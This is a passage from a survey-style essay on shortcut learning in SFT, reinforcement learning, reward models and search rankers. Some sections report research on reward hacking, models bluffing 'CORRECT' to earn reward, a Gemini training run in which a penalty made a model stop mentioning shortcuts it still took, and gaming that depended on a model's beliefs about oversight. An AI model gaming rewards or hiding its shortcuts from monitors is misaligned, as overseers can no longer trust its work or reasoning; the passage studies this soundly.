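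One explanation for GRPO's lead is that it trains on better data. It learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards, so it in effect trains on problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues this for models that process images. In its experiments, which included image classification, SFT on examples filtered by difficulty could outdo GRPO out of distribution. Chaudhry tried a similar filter, and it didn't help. RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on the 73 selected problems than on the full mixed set, though running the same model on another machine could change its score by 2.3 points. Chaudhry didn't test the filter that had worked best for images, which also kept the easy examples.

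Sampling new answers during training explains a little more of the difference. RFT learns from answers that the starting model wrote, while GRPO samples new ones from the current model at each of its 300 steps. Chaudhry repeated RFT three times, each time with answers from the latest model, and recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The rest may come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, its higher learning rate or its more frequent sampling, but the experiment can't separate these.

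Lambert makes a related point about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which, unlike SFT, judges whole responses and also shows the model which ones to avoid. Lambert considers this difference important and says that RLHF generalises far better. Negative examples could help against a shortcut, but only if the shortcut sometimes leads to a wrong answer and that answer earns less reward. In the original card game, a model that always counted a king as 10 would have received full reward throughout training. Nothing in the reward favoured reading the instruction, so the better results of reinforcement learning there must have had another cause, perhaps that it changed the starting model less.

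### Planted cues and document types

The card and Sokoban experiments reveal a shortcut only when a rule changes. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted cues directly, at rates of 10% and 90%. They compared 162 checkpoints trained with SFT, DPO or KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. SFT did better when models had to answer questions about documents, while DPO and KTO did better in arithmetic.

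No method was therefore the most robust on every task, and a study of only one of these tasks would have given a misleading ranking. One possible reason for the variation is that the methods use different loss functions. SFT trains a model to reproduce the supplied answers, including any cue in their wording. DPO compares preferred and rejected answers, so it teaches the model little about a phrase that is equally common in both. If the phrase occurs mainly in preferred answers, DPO pushes the model towards it. The outcome then depends on how the experimenters build the pairs as much as on the method.

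The study did not include reinforcement learning, so it can't settle the dispute that Chu and colleagues began. Other work gives little reason to expect reinforcement learning to avoid shortcuts. Reinforcement learning also favours features that are easy to extract, and in the experiments on models that abandon correct answers, a final stage of it made them follow misleading cues more.

There is less evidence about classification, where an answer is a single label and the model may not reason at all. Jungo and Fischer (2025), in *Rule-based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning for sorting images of documents by type. Reinforcement learning tended to do better on images from a different source, document types missing from training, and a different form of input. This agrees with Chu and colleagues' results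 for red suits and new cities. But the experiment had no planted cue, so it can't show whether the SFT model had relied on layout, a logo or particular words. To find out, someone would have to plant such a cue and train both models on the same images and labels, with equally varied instructions and the same opportunity to reason.

### New results in mathematics

The card game and the counting task use problems that people can already solve, so one can always suspect that a model has seen the answers before. AI's mathematical results of 2026 remove that suspicion for a different class of problems, those that people had not solved. In November, for example, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a faster method, which uses no randomness, for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas, as Scott Aaronson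 reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

These results rule out mere recall of training items, because nobody had written the solutions down. Proofs also leave less room for shortcuts than arithmetic problems where a program checks only the final number, because every step has to be valid. But the results don't show which stage of training produced the ability, because nobody has compared otherwise identical models, one trained with SFT alone and one with reinforcement learning alone, on the same open problems.

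These comparisons also provide less evidence about tasks without a reliable check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It usually takes judgment to decide whether a document is useful to someone searching for help, or whether one essay is better than another. A model trained on such judgments can satisfy the judge through length or a confident tone, and these tasks have no equivalent of a proof checker to catch it.

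## Reinforcement learning rewards and reward models

A reward tests a model many thousands of times during training, and after each round the weights change to make higher-scoring answers more probable. If a shortcut scores as well as the intended rule on these tests, the reward does not favour the intended rule.

This can go wrong in two ways. Sometimes the reward doesn't match the intended rule, so it rewards answers that the designers would reject. Scoring highly without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking, and *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a problem that persists in recent frontier models. In other cases the reward is right about every training example, but the model still learns a cue because following it earned as much reward as following the rule. In the card game, a model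 that always counted a king as 10 lost no reward until the rule changed. A stricter check can repair a faulty reward, but removing a cue that always agreed with a correct reward requires changing the examples.

When the reward is learned, a shortcut in the reward model can become a flaw in the reward used to train a language model. For example, if a reward model trained on sound human judgments picks up length as a cue, any language model then trained against it is rewarded for length.

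### Random rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports these figures and adds that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. The gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

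The systematic effect of random rewards is surprising. If a coin toss decides each reward, correct and wrong answers both have an expected advantage of zero, so the updates to the model should cancel out on average.

According to Shao and colleagues, updates from random rewards don't cancel out because GRPO, the training algorithm, normally clips its updates. Clipping stops GRPO from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion, often a fifth, in one round. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by a fifth, because probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping never blocks an increase, but it does block a decrease below 0.72. For a token with a probability of 0.01, clipping blocks movement in both directions. Random rewards would therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. This model mostly reasoned in the style of computer code, which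 seems to have suited the problems.

Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark free of such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines why a model that had memorised the answers didn't give them before reinforcement learning, and argues that this training switches the model from reasoning to recall. If so, the random rewards activated a shortcut that the model had already learned in pre-training.

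A third group of researchers calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a training signal, found gains in models outside the Qwen family, and attributed them to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. It argues that its training problems don't overlap with Qwen's training data, but the model may still have seen the test problems.

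*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the idea that random rewards bring out abilities a model already has. In one experiment, the training questions were strings of random tokens, and coin tosses set the rewards. OLMo 2's final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The same was true of Qwen and Llama models. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics. The proposed explanation is that the instruction prompts the model to attempt something useful, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

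The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute remains open. Random rewards don't always help, and in Chaudhry's experiments they lowered accuracy. But the results make random rewards a necessary control. If a model improves almost as much with random rewards as with the real reward, its improvement is poor evidence that it learned anything from the real reward, let alone the intended rule.

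### A reward for saying "correct"

A reward can also be accurate about everything it checks and still teach a model to always give the same answer. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied models that judge whether a short Python program has a bug. A model can answer BUGGY and supply an input that makes the program fail, which a checker can confirm by running the program on that input. It can also answer CORRECT, but tests can't confirm that in general, because a program can pass them and still have a bug. The reward therefore credited every CORRECT answer, including those on buggy programs, which Bottman and Oblomkov call bluffs.

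Let $b$ be the reward for answering CORRECT, $r$ the reward for a valid failing input, and $p$ the share of the model's attempts at a failing input that are valid. On a buggy program, bluffing with CORRECT always earns $b$, while attempting a failing input earns $pr$ on average. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's mean, so in any group containing both kinds of answer, it favours the attempt only if $pr > b$.

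That comparison leaves out the correct programs. On those, CORRECT is the right answer, and learning to give it there also makes it more likely on buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model report more bugs exactly when $\tilde{p}r/b$ exceeds $1 + \kappa$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{c\,s\,W_o}{b\,W_t}$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate with extra weight on buggy programs where the model is still uncertain of the verdict. $W_t$ measures the model's uncertainty over all the buggy programs, and $W_o$ measures it over the correct ones. Each program contributes $h(1-h)$, where $h$ is the probability of answering BUGGY, so a program contributes nothing when the model is certain. $s$ measures how far training on one class carries over to the other, relative to how far it carries over within the buggy class. $c$ is what the model loses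 on average by calling a correct program buggy, which in this task equals $b$.

The mix of programs therefore matters as well as the rewards. Doubling the number of similar correct programs would double $W_o$, and with it $\kappa$, so finding bugs would need a higher reward to persist.

One model was a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. Before reinforcement learning, 73.5% of its attempts were valid, $\tilde{p}$ was 0.67 and $1 + \kappa$ was between 1.9 and 2.0. The payment for CORRECT is 1 throughout the table, which shows one run for each setting.

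| Training programs | Payment for a valid failing input | $\tilde{p}r/b$ at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half correct, half buggy | 1.29 | 0.87 | Calls at most 3% of buggy programs buggy |
| Half correct, half buggy | 1.70 | 1.14 | Almost stops reporting bugs, then starts to recover |
| Half correct, half buggy | 2.72 | 1.82 | Still reports most bugs, and calls 79% of correct programs correct |
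| Half correct, half buggy | 4.08 | 2.73 | Reports 93% of bugs, but calls only 45% of correct programs correct |
| Buggy only | 1.70 | 1.14 | Calls no correct program correct after 30 steps |

Before this training, the model called 80% of correct programs correct. With a reward of 1.70, the condition fails at first because 1.14 is below the threshold of 1.9. As the model becomes certain about the correct programs, $W_o$ shrinks and $\kappa$ falls towards zero. The threshold then drops to about 1, which is below 1.14, so the model begins to report bugs again. Training without any correct programs avoids this dip in bug reports, but then nothing stops the model from calling every program buggy.

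In the run with the lowest reward setting, the reward was clearly faulty, since bluffing scored higher than looking for bugs. In the run with the highest setting, the reward was right for every correct program, since only the answer CORRECT received any reward. The model still learned to call about half of these programs buggy, because the stronger lesson from the buggy programs carried over to the correct ones.

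Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether the check itself matters, using a logic task in which the model had to decide whether a fact follows from given rules. Some models received a reward for a refutation only if a checker accepted it. Others received rewards at random, with the same average reward at the start. With both rewards set slightly below the threshold, all four models trained with the checker first drifted towards bluffing and then recovered, ending with 68–85% honest verdicts. All the models trained with random rewards collapsed. The checker had raised the share of valid refutations from 77% to about 86%, enough for honest attempts to earn more reward than bluffs.

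The collapsed models still represented the distinction between true and false. A probe trained before reinforcement learning still ranked facts that follow higher than facts that don't in 92–99% of comparisons. As with BERT on HANS, the information was present in the activations, but the models didn't use it in their answers. A bad score after reinforcement learning can therefore reflect what the training rewarded rather than what the model can represent.

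These models were small, and by design the reward did not include tests that would have exposed the bluffs. The most effective remedy was to give a large reward for refutations at first, then reduce it once the model had become good at them. On the harder version of the logic task, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a reward level where the untrained starting model fell to between 4% and 15%.

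### Penalizing what a model admits

Penalizing a model for gaming its reward requires a way to detect the gaming, and it may be easier for the model to avoid detection than to stop gaming. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Words related to reward hacking became 61% less common in that reasoning, and the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

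The accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*, gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not feed into any released model. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during the run, so the penalty doesn't seem to have reduced the cheating. At the end, the model still mentioned 63.6% of the shortcuts it took. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, words related to hacking stayed about as common as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less.

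A model can avoid a penalty on reasoning that mentions a shortcut by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Only the first option reduces its reward, whenever a shortcut would have scored well. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a penalty also makes it harder to tell from the reasoning which rule a model follows, because training may have changed the explanation without changing the rule.

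Hu and colleagues try to avoid this by letting the model learn from detected hacks instead of penalizing them. They confine the resulting weight changes to separate parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, the method also prevented hacks that the monitor had missed, though they tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

Whether a model exploits a faulty reward also depends on the model. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the model already produces it at least occasionally. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which Llama 3.1 8B resisted hacking even after researchers primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A model can also learn something more sophisticated than a surface cue. An analysis of several recent models, *why do models task game*, found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's gaming depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's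 ability and whether partial success earned points. Following a rule such as "do what this grader will accept" requires some understanding of the task and the grader, so a challenge set built around word cues would not reveal it.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

Many tasks have no program that can check the answer, so developers train a reward model on human choices. It reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. The usual training data are pairs in which somebody preferred one answer, $y_w$, to another, $y_l$. Training minimises the average of

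$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer. If the first answer scores 1 point higher, the probability is about 73%, and if the scores are equal, it is 50%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability. DPO's loss has the same form, with $\beta g(y)$ in place of the score, so DPO can learn cues from pairs in the same way.

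Suppose the preferred answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs. A reward model that uses only length minimizes its loss by scoring the longer answer higher by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. This lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.61 and picks the preferred answer 70% of the time. Unless the model has learned everything else that explains the preferences, giving longer answers somewhat higher scores will usually lower the loss further.

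Length was the first such cue to become notorious. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that reward models' scores correlated strongly with text length, and other researchers observed that answers tended to get longer after reinforcement learning. Developers have since tried penalizing length in the training objective and separating length from quality inside the reward model.

Relying on a superficial cue does more damage in a reward model than in a classifier with the same accuracy. A classifier just labels the inputs it is given, but a language model in training effectively searches for answers that the reward model overrates, and it can write answers longer than any in the reward model's training data. Similar doubts apply to language models that judge search results when developers use those judgments as training labels.

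### Edits that should not change the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on edited prompts and answers from RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs. The 28 edits included paraphrases, typing errors, extra spaces around punctuation and a row of quotation marks at each end of the text. Most of the edits applied equally to the better and the worse answer, so the better one should still have scored higher, even if an edit made the text uglier. All ten models became less accurate, in some cases dropping below 50%, which is worse than guessing.

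In every RewardBench maths problem, the correct solution put its final answer in a box and the wrong one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, as one of 28 edits to the benchmark, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. The model evidently judged more than the format, since otherwise its accuracy would have fallen to nearly zero, but part of its original score came from a cue that has nothing to do with mathematics. The classifier with the best original score lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits, so the benchmark was also an unreliable guide to which model was better.

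Wu and colleagues then trained reward models to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. To the usual loss on human ratings they added

$$\alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the paraphrase and $\alpha$ sets how much consistency matters. The table compares an ordinary reward model with one trained this way.

| Kind of task | Ordinary: original | Ordinary: edited | With paraphrase training: original | With paraphrase training: edited |
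|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The gains carried over to edits quite unlike paraphrases, which suggests that the method does more than teach the model to handle one kind of edit. But the smaller drop in accuracy on edited pairs overstates the improvement. Wu and colleagues report that the drop on difficult chat roughly halved, from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, and in the safety tasks the new model was worse on both the original and the edited pairs. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from cues in the benchmark, and losing that part would do little harm, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much it was.

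The quality of the answers a reward model helps produce is a better check. When Wu and colleagues used the two reward models to select or train on answers, the answers obtained with the more consistent model won up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was another language model, which may be biased toward certain styles, although controlling for length did not change the overall result.

### Scoring a solution without its question

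A reward model for mathematics should judge whether a solution answers the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question and found that the scores changed surprisingly little. Their reward models were trained on solutions labelled right or wrong, not on pairs of solutions. Some judged the whole solution and others judged each step. In one experiment, a small Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem and the reward model picked one. The table gives average accuracy over four maths tests.

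| What the reward model read | Whole-solution model | Step-by-step model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a single solution, no selection) | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Solution and a different question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

When the reward models were not shown the question, using them to select solutions still gave 71% and 77% of the original benefit. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it follows from the problem.

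The result for missing questions is like the early finding that a classifier could do natural language inference from the hypothesis alone. It shows how much can be judged from the solution alone, but not that the model ignores the question when one is provided. A written solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, and a teacher could find many arithmetic errors without seeing the problem.

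The results with mismatched questions count somewhat against Xu and colleagues' conclusion. Nearly all eight solutions are wrong when paired with a different question, so a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer one and would do about as well as no selection. The models' results were close to that. Changing the numbers in the question also changed the scores a great deal, as expected if the models compare the solution with the problem. The evidence supports the more limited claim that these models check whether question and solution fit together but get much of their accuracy from the solution alone. Testing whether they can detect a bad inference would require contrast pairs, which are two equally fluent solutions to the same question, only one of which contains an invalid step.

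### Training on ties

More preference data of the same kind won't remove a cue like length. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof that DPO can rely on such a cue even with unlimited data, either because the cue predicts the preferred answer directly or because it accompanies something that does. For example, thorough answers tend to be longer, so training can reward length as well as thoroughness, even if nobody values length itself.

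Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the cue. Each answer counts as the winner half the time. If the model currently gives one of them a lead of $m$, the average loss on the tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest when $m$ is zero. At a lead of 2 the loss is 1.13, compared with 0.69 at no lead, so training pushes the model to stop favouring either answer. Since the two differ only in the cue, this reduces the weight on the cue.

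Some ties are much more useful than others because the strength of the push is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, which is about 0.10 for a lead of 0.2 and 0.76 for a lead of 2. Moya and colleagues therefore first train a model on the ordinary pairs, measure its lead on every available tie, and keep those with the largest leads, whichever answer is ahead. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that no other selection based on the leads alone is better on average, at least when the ties have a small weight in training.

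They tested this with DPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels. The better hotel depended on price, distance, star rating and some random variation, but in training, seven other fields, such as the age of the building, usually indicated which hotel was better. In the other task, the model had to prefer the safer of two answers, which usually contained more emojis in training. They reversed both patterns in the tests.

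| Task | Accuracy with 500 random ties | Accuracy with 500 selected ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel data, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. A method that needed more computation, estimating each tie's effect from the model's gradients, did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis. The emoji problem was still far from solved, since the model got nearly a third of the pairs wrong when the emojis were misleading.

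In both tasks, the model learned a cue even though the training labels were correct. Ties help because they separate the cue from the label, but only if someone has noticed the cue and can change it without changing the quality of the answer. This is easy with emojis and much harder with length, because a shorter answer often leaves something out. Labelling such a pair as a tie means judging that the missing part had no value. If readers did value it, the ties would make the training signal wrong and teach the model to ignore something they wanted.

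## Controlled tests of search and ranking models

Word overlap is an unwanted cue when a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, but it is partly legitimate in search, because a document that answers a question about goldfish will usually mention goldfish. To find shortcuts in search models, researchers therefore need documents that match a query's words about equally well but differ in whether they answer it.

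Many search systems use a dense retriever to search the whole collection, then a reranker to reorder the best results. The retriever is fast because it computes the document vectors before any query arrives. A cross-encoder, a common kind of reranker, processes the query together with one document at a time. It can compare their wording directly, but it is too slow to run on a whole collection.

### How search models learn what is relevant

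Many evaluations rely on judges at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who grade passages from 0 to 3. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) describes the grades: a passage gets a 3 if it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer, a 2 if the answer is unclear or buried in other material, a 1 if it seems related but doesn't answer the query, and a 0 if it has nothing to do with the query. When researchers need a yes or a no, they count only grades 2 and 3 as relevant. A relevant passage is therefore meant to answer the query, not just share its topic.

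Retrievers usually learn from queries that each come with a relevant passage. For a query $q$, its relevant passage $d^+$ and some other passages $d_i^-$, the contrastive loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(q,\,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,\,d^+)} + \sum_i e^{s(q,\,d_i^-)}}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for a query and a passage. The loss falls as the relevant passage's score rises relative to the others, so what the model learns depends on which other passages it has to beat. The cheapest choice is to reuse passages that belong to other queries in the same training batch. Suppose the relevant passage scores 5 and three passages on unrelated topics score 0. The loss is 0.02, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn. Now replace one of the three with a near-copy of the relevant passage that states the opposite and also scores 5. The loss rises to 0.70. A retriever that recognises only topics does almost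 perfectly in the first case and can only guess between two passages in the second.

Developers can find harder passages by taking ones that a search system ranks highly but nobody has labelled relevant. Many of these are relevant, however. *RRRA* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 70% of them are relevant in MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries that developers often use for training. Treating such passages as wrong answers trains the retriever to rank documents that satisfy the query lower.

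A reranker can use the same loss or learn to answer "yes" or "no". In the second case, a language model reads the query and the passage, and its scores for the two words give the probability that the passage is relevant:

$$p = \frac{e^{s_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{s_{\text{yes}}} + e^{s_{\text{no}}}}$$

The yes/no loss is $-\log p$ for a relevant passage and $-\log(1-p)$ for any other. It scores each passage separately, while the contrastive loss compares passages for the same query. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning or Contrastive Learning?*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained rerankers for text and images with each loss. The yes/no loss averaged 58.1 on their benchmark and the contrastive loss 56.4. The contrastive version reached 57.9 when it used the yes/no loss's update sizes, so most of the difference came from the size of the weight updates. Neither loss depends on why a passage is relevant,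 so any cue that predicts the labels can lower it.

### Word matching inside a reranker

BM25 is a formula for ranking documents by the query words they contain. A standard version is

$$\sum_{t \in q} \mathrm{IDF}(t)\;\frac{f_t\,(k+1)}{f_t + k\,(1 - b + b\,L)}$$

$f_t$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the document, and $L$ is the document's length divided by the average length. $\mathrm{IDF}(t)$ is larger for words that few documents contain, so "goldfish" counts for more than "grow". The constant $k$ controls how quickly repetition stops helping, and $b$ controls how much length counts against a document. With $k = 1$ and a document of average length, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence, 1.33 for two and 1.82 for ten.

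In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) found a similar computation in a small BERT-based reranker trained on MS MARCO. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows an effect from one component of the network to the next. Thirteen attention heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, match each query word to the same word in the document and, more weakly, to words with similar meanings. The heads' output also reflects repetition and document length. When Lu and colleagues replaced this output with its average, the mean score of documents with an added query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4.

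The model's table of word vectors encodes word rarity largely along one direction. Editing a word's value along that direction changed how much the word counted. For example, making "computer" look rarer generally raised the score of a document containing only that word. Four attention heads near the output then appear to add up the matches, weighted by rarity. A linear formula built from these parts had a median correlation of 0.84 with the reranker's scores across groups of queries of different lengths, compared with 0.46 for plain BM25.

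The linear formula describes much of how the reranker scores documents, but a correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variation in scores unexplained. The unexplained part affects ranking quality. On NDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, the formula averaged 0.45, compared with 0.51 for the reranker and 0.53 for plain BM25. Lu and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the variation comes from world knowledge, other attention heads or parts of the network they did not examine.

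Whether matching words and their near-synonyms is a shortcut depends on the documents the reranker must choose between. Matches are good evidence of relevance when one document is about goldfish and another is about tax law, but they can lead the reranker to pick the wrong document when both are about goldfish and only one answers the question. To trace the heads, Lu and colleagues used edits such as adding the word "Quebec" to the end of a document about Quebec, which tells a reader nothing new but gives BM25 another match to count.

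Larger language models do not simply reproduce BM25's rankings. In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, Arat and Sefer (2026) had three of them rank the same 345 groups of eight news articles. They measured agreement with BM25 by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. Tau was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.33 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini. This rules out that the models merely imitate exact word matching, but they could still be using a looser form of matching. The reranker that Lu and colleagues analyzed also agreed only moderately with plain BM25, with a median rank correlation of 0.46, even though matching accounted for much of its score.

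### Documents that match but lack the answer

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on pairs of documents made from Wikipedia articles. Each test used 250 factual queries, such as who published a certain video game. Every article had exactly one sentence containing both the subject of the query and the answer, so the researchers could move that sentence, shorten the text around it or remove the answer. In four of the tests, both documents in a pair contained the answer.

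| Preference | Document that scored higher | Document that scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Only the sentence with the answer | The same sentence followed by other text |
| Early | The answer in the first sentence | The answer in the last sentence |
| Repeated | Other sentences repeat the subject's name | Other sentences leave the name out |
| Literal | The name as it appears in the query | Another form of the name |

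Fayyaz and colleagues compared the preferences using t-statistics, which divide the average difference in score by its standard error. By this measure, brevity, early position and literal matching had the strongest effects, often outweighing the presence of an answer. The t-statistic measures how consistent a difference is across queries, not how far it would move a document in a ranked list.

Some of these preferences are also reasonable. Under the NIST grades, a passage devoted to the query earns a 3 and one that mixes the answer with a lot of other material earns a 2. Favouring the shorter document can therefore be correct, but it is an error when that document has no answer.

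The last test set up that situation by combining several cues. For the query about who published *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document gave the game's name twice and then said it had received mixed reviews. The other had a sentence naming the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of eight sentences about a town in Nigeria. Each of the eight retrievers chose the document with the answer in fewer than 10% of pairs. The worst two chose it once in 250 pairs, and the best, ReasonIR-8B, chose it 20 times.

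A document that is eight-ninths about something else is an extreme case, and we can't tell which cue contributed most to the error because the test combined several. But the ranking is wrong by any ordinary idea of relevance, and such errors can affect the answers people get. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the repetitive document, the retrievers always ranked it above the document with the true answer. GPT-4o models given the false document answered less accurately than they did with no document.

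### Passages that name the expected answer

A retriever's knowledge can also act as a cue. If the language model it was built from associates a certain answer with the query, the retriever may return passages containing that answer instead of passages that address the question. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested this on eight retrievers with short sentences built from known facts.

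One query asked for the citizenship of Mukul Roy, an Indian politician. The researchers first measured how strongly the model expected "India" over a randomly chosen alternative, "Bulgaria", by comparing the log-probabilities of the two words after "Mukul Roy is a citizen of":

$$x = \log p(\text{India}) - \log p(\text{Bulgaria})$$

They sampled 1,000 cases with positive $x$ for each retriever. One comparison set "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" against the same sentence with "Bulgaria". Both sentences address the query equally directly, so a retriever that matched only the subject and relation would score them equally. The other set "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" against "Mukul Roy died in India", which names the expected country but does not address the query.

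In both comparisons, the more strongly a model predicted an answer, the more its retrieval scores favoured the sentence with that answer. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.52 when only the country changed and from 0.13 to 0.30 when the predicted country was paired with the wrong relation. The table shows five of the eight retrievers.

| Retriever | Correlation, same relation | Chose expected answer | Correlation, wrong relation | Chose wrong relation |
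|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

Choosing "India" over "Bulgaria" is harmless here because India is the right answer. The wrong-relation results are more worrying, but their averages depend heavily on which facts were tested. Qwen3-Embedding-8B chose the wrong sentence in 99% of cases about who manufactured a product, where the substitutes included statements about who owned it, but in none of the cases about diplomatic relations, where the substitute was a statement about a shared border. The correlations are more informative than the averages because they also appeared within single kinds of fact. For the wrong relation, they were positive in 75 of the 91 combinations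 of model and relation that had enough examples.

This preference probably existed before retrieval training. Avigad and colleagues measured the expected answer with each of the eight language models as it was before that training, and the results still correlated positively with the finished retriever's scores in every case. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning often reuses what a model has already learned.

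A retriever with this bias can do well on tests of familiar facts but fail when a fact changes or a question has several good answers. Avigad and colleagues tested retrievers on questions with several valid answers, using real passages instead of templates. Every retriever tended to rank evidence for more expected answers above evidence for less expected ones, though this may be partly because passages about well-known answers are clearer.

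### Negation and paired accuracy

Negation is a cleaner test than most of these cues because a tiny change can reverse which document is relevant. NevIR, a benchmark from 2023, consists of pairs of passages that differ in a negation, such as "The box is locked" and "The box is unlocked". Each pair has two queries, one for each passage. A pair counts as correct only if the model ranks the right passage first for both queries.

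This measure is called paired accuracy. A model that guesses has a 50% chance on each query, so it gets both right $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 25\%$ of the time. A model that ignores the negation tends to rank the same passage first for both queries, so it scores close to zero, like a model that ignores the edits in a contrast set. A score well below 25% therefore suggests that a model consistently ignores the negation.

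*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original NevIR experiments and added newer models. People score 100% on the NevIR test, according to the original study.

| Type of model | How it compares query and passage | Paired accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Weights on individual words | 2.0–9.9% | SPLADE-v3 |
| Late interaction | One vector per word or word piece | 12.8–19.8% | ColBERTv1 |
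| Dense retriever | One vector per text | 6.5–39.0% | GritLM-7B |
| Cross-encoder | Reads the query with one passage | 24.9–65.2% | Jina reranker v2 |
| Language model ranking a list | Reads the query with all the passages | 11.4–77.3% | o3-mini |

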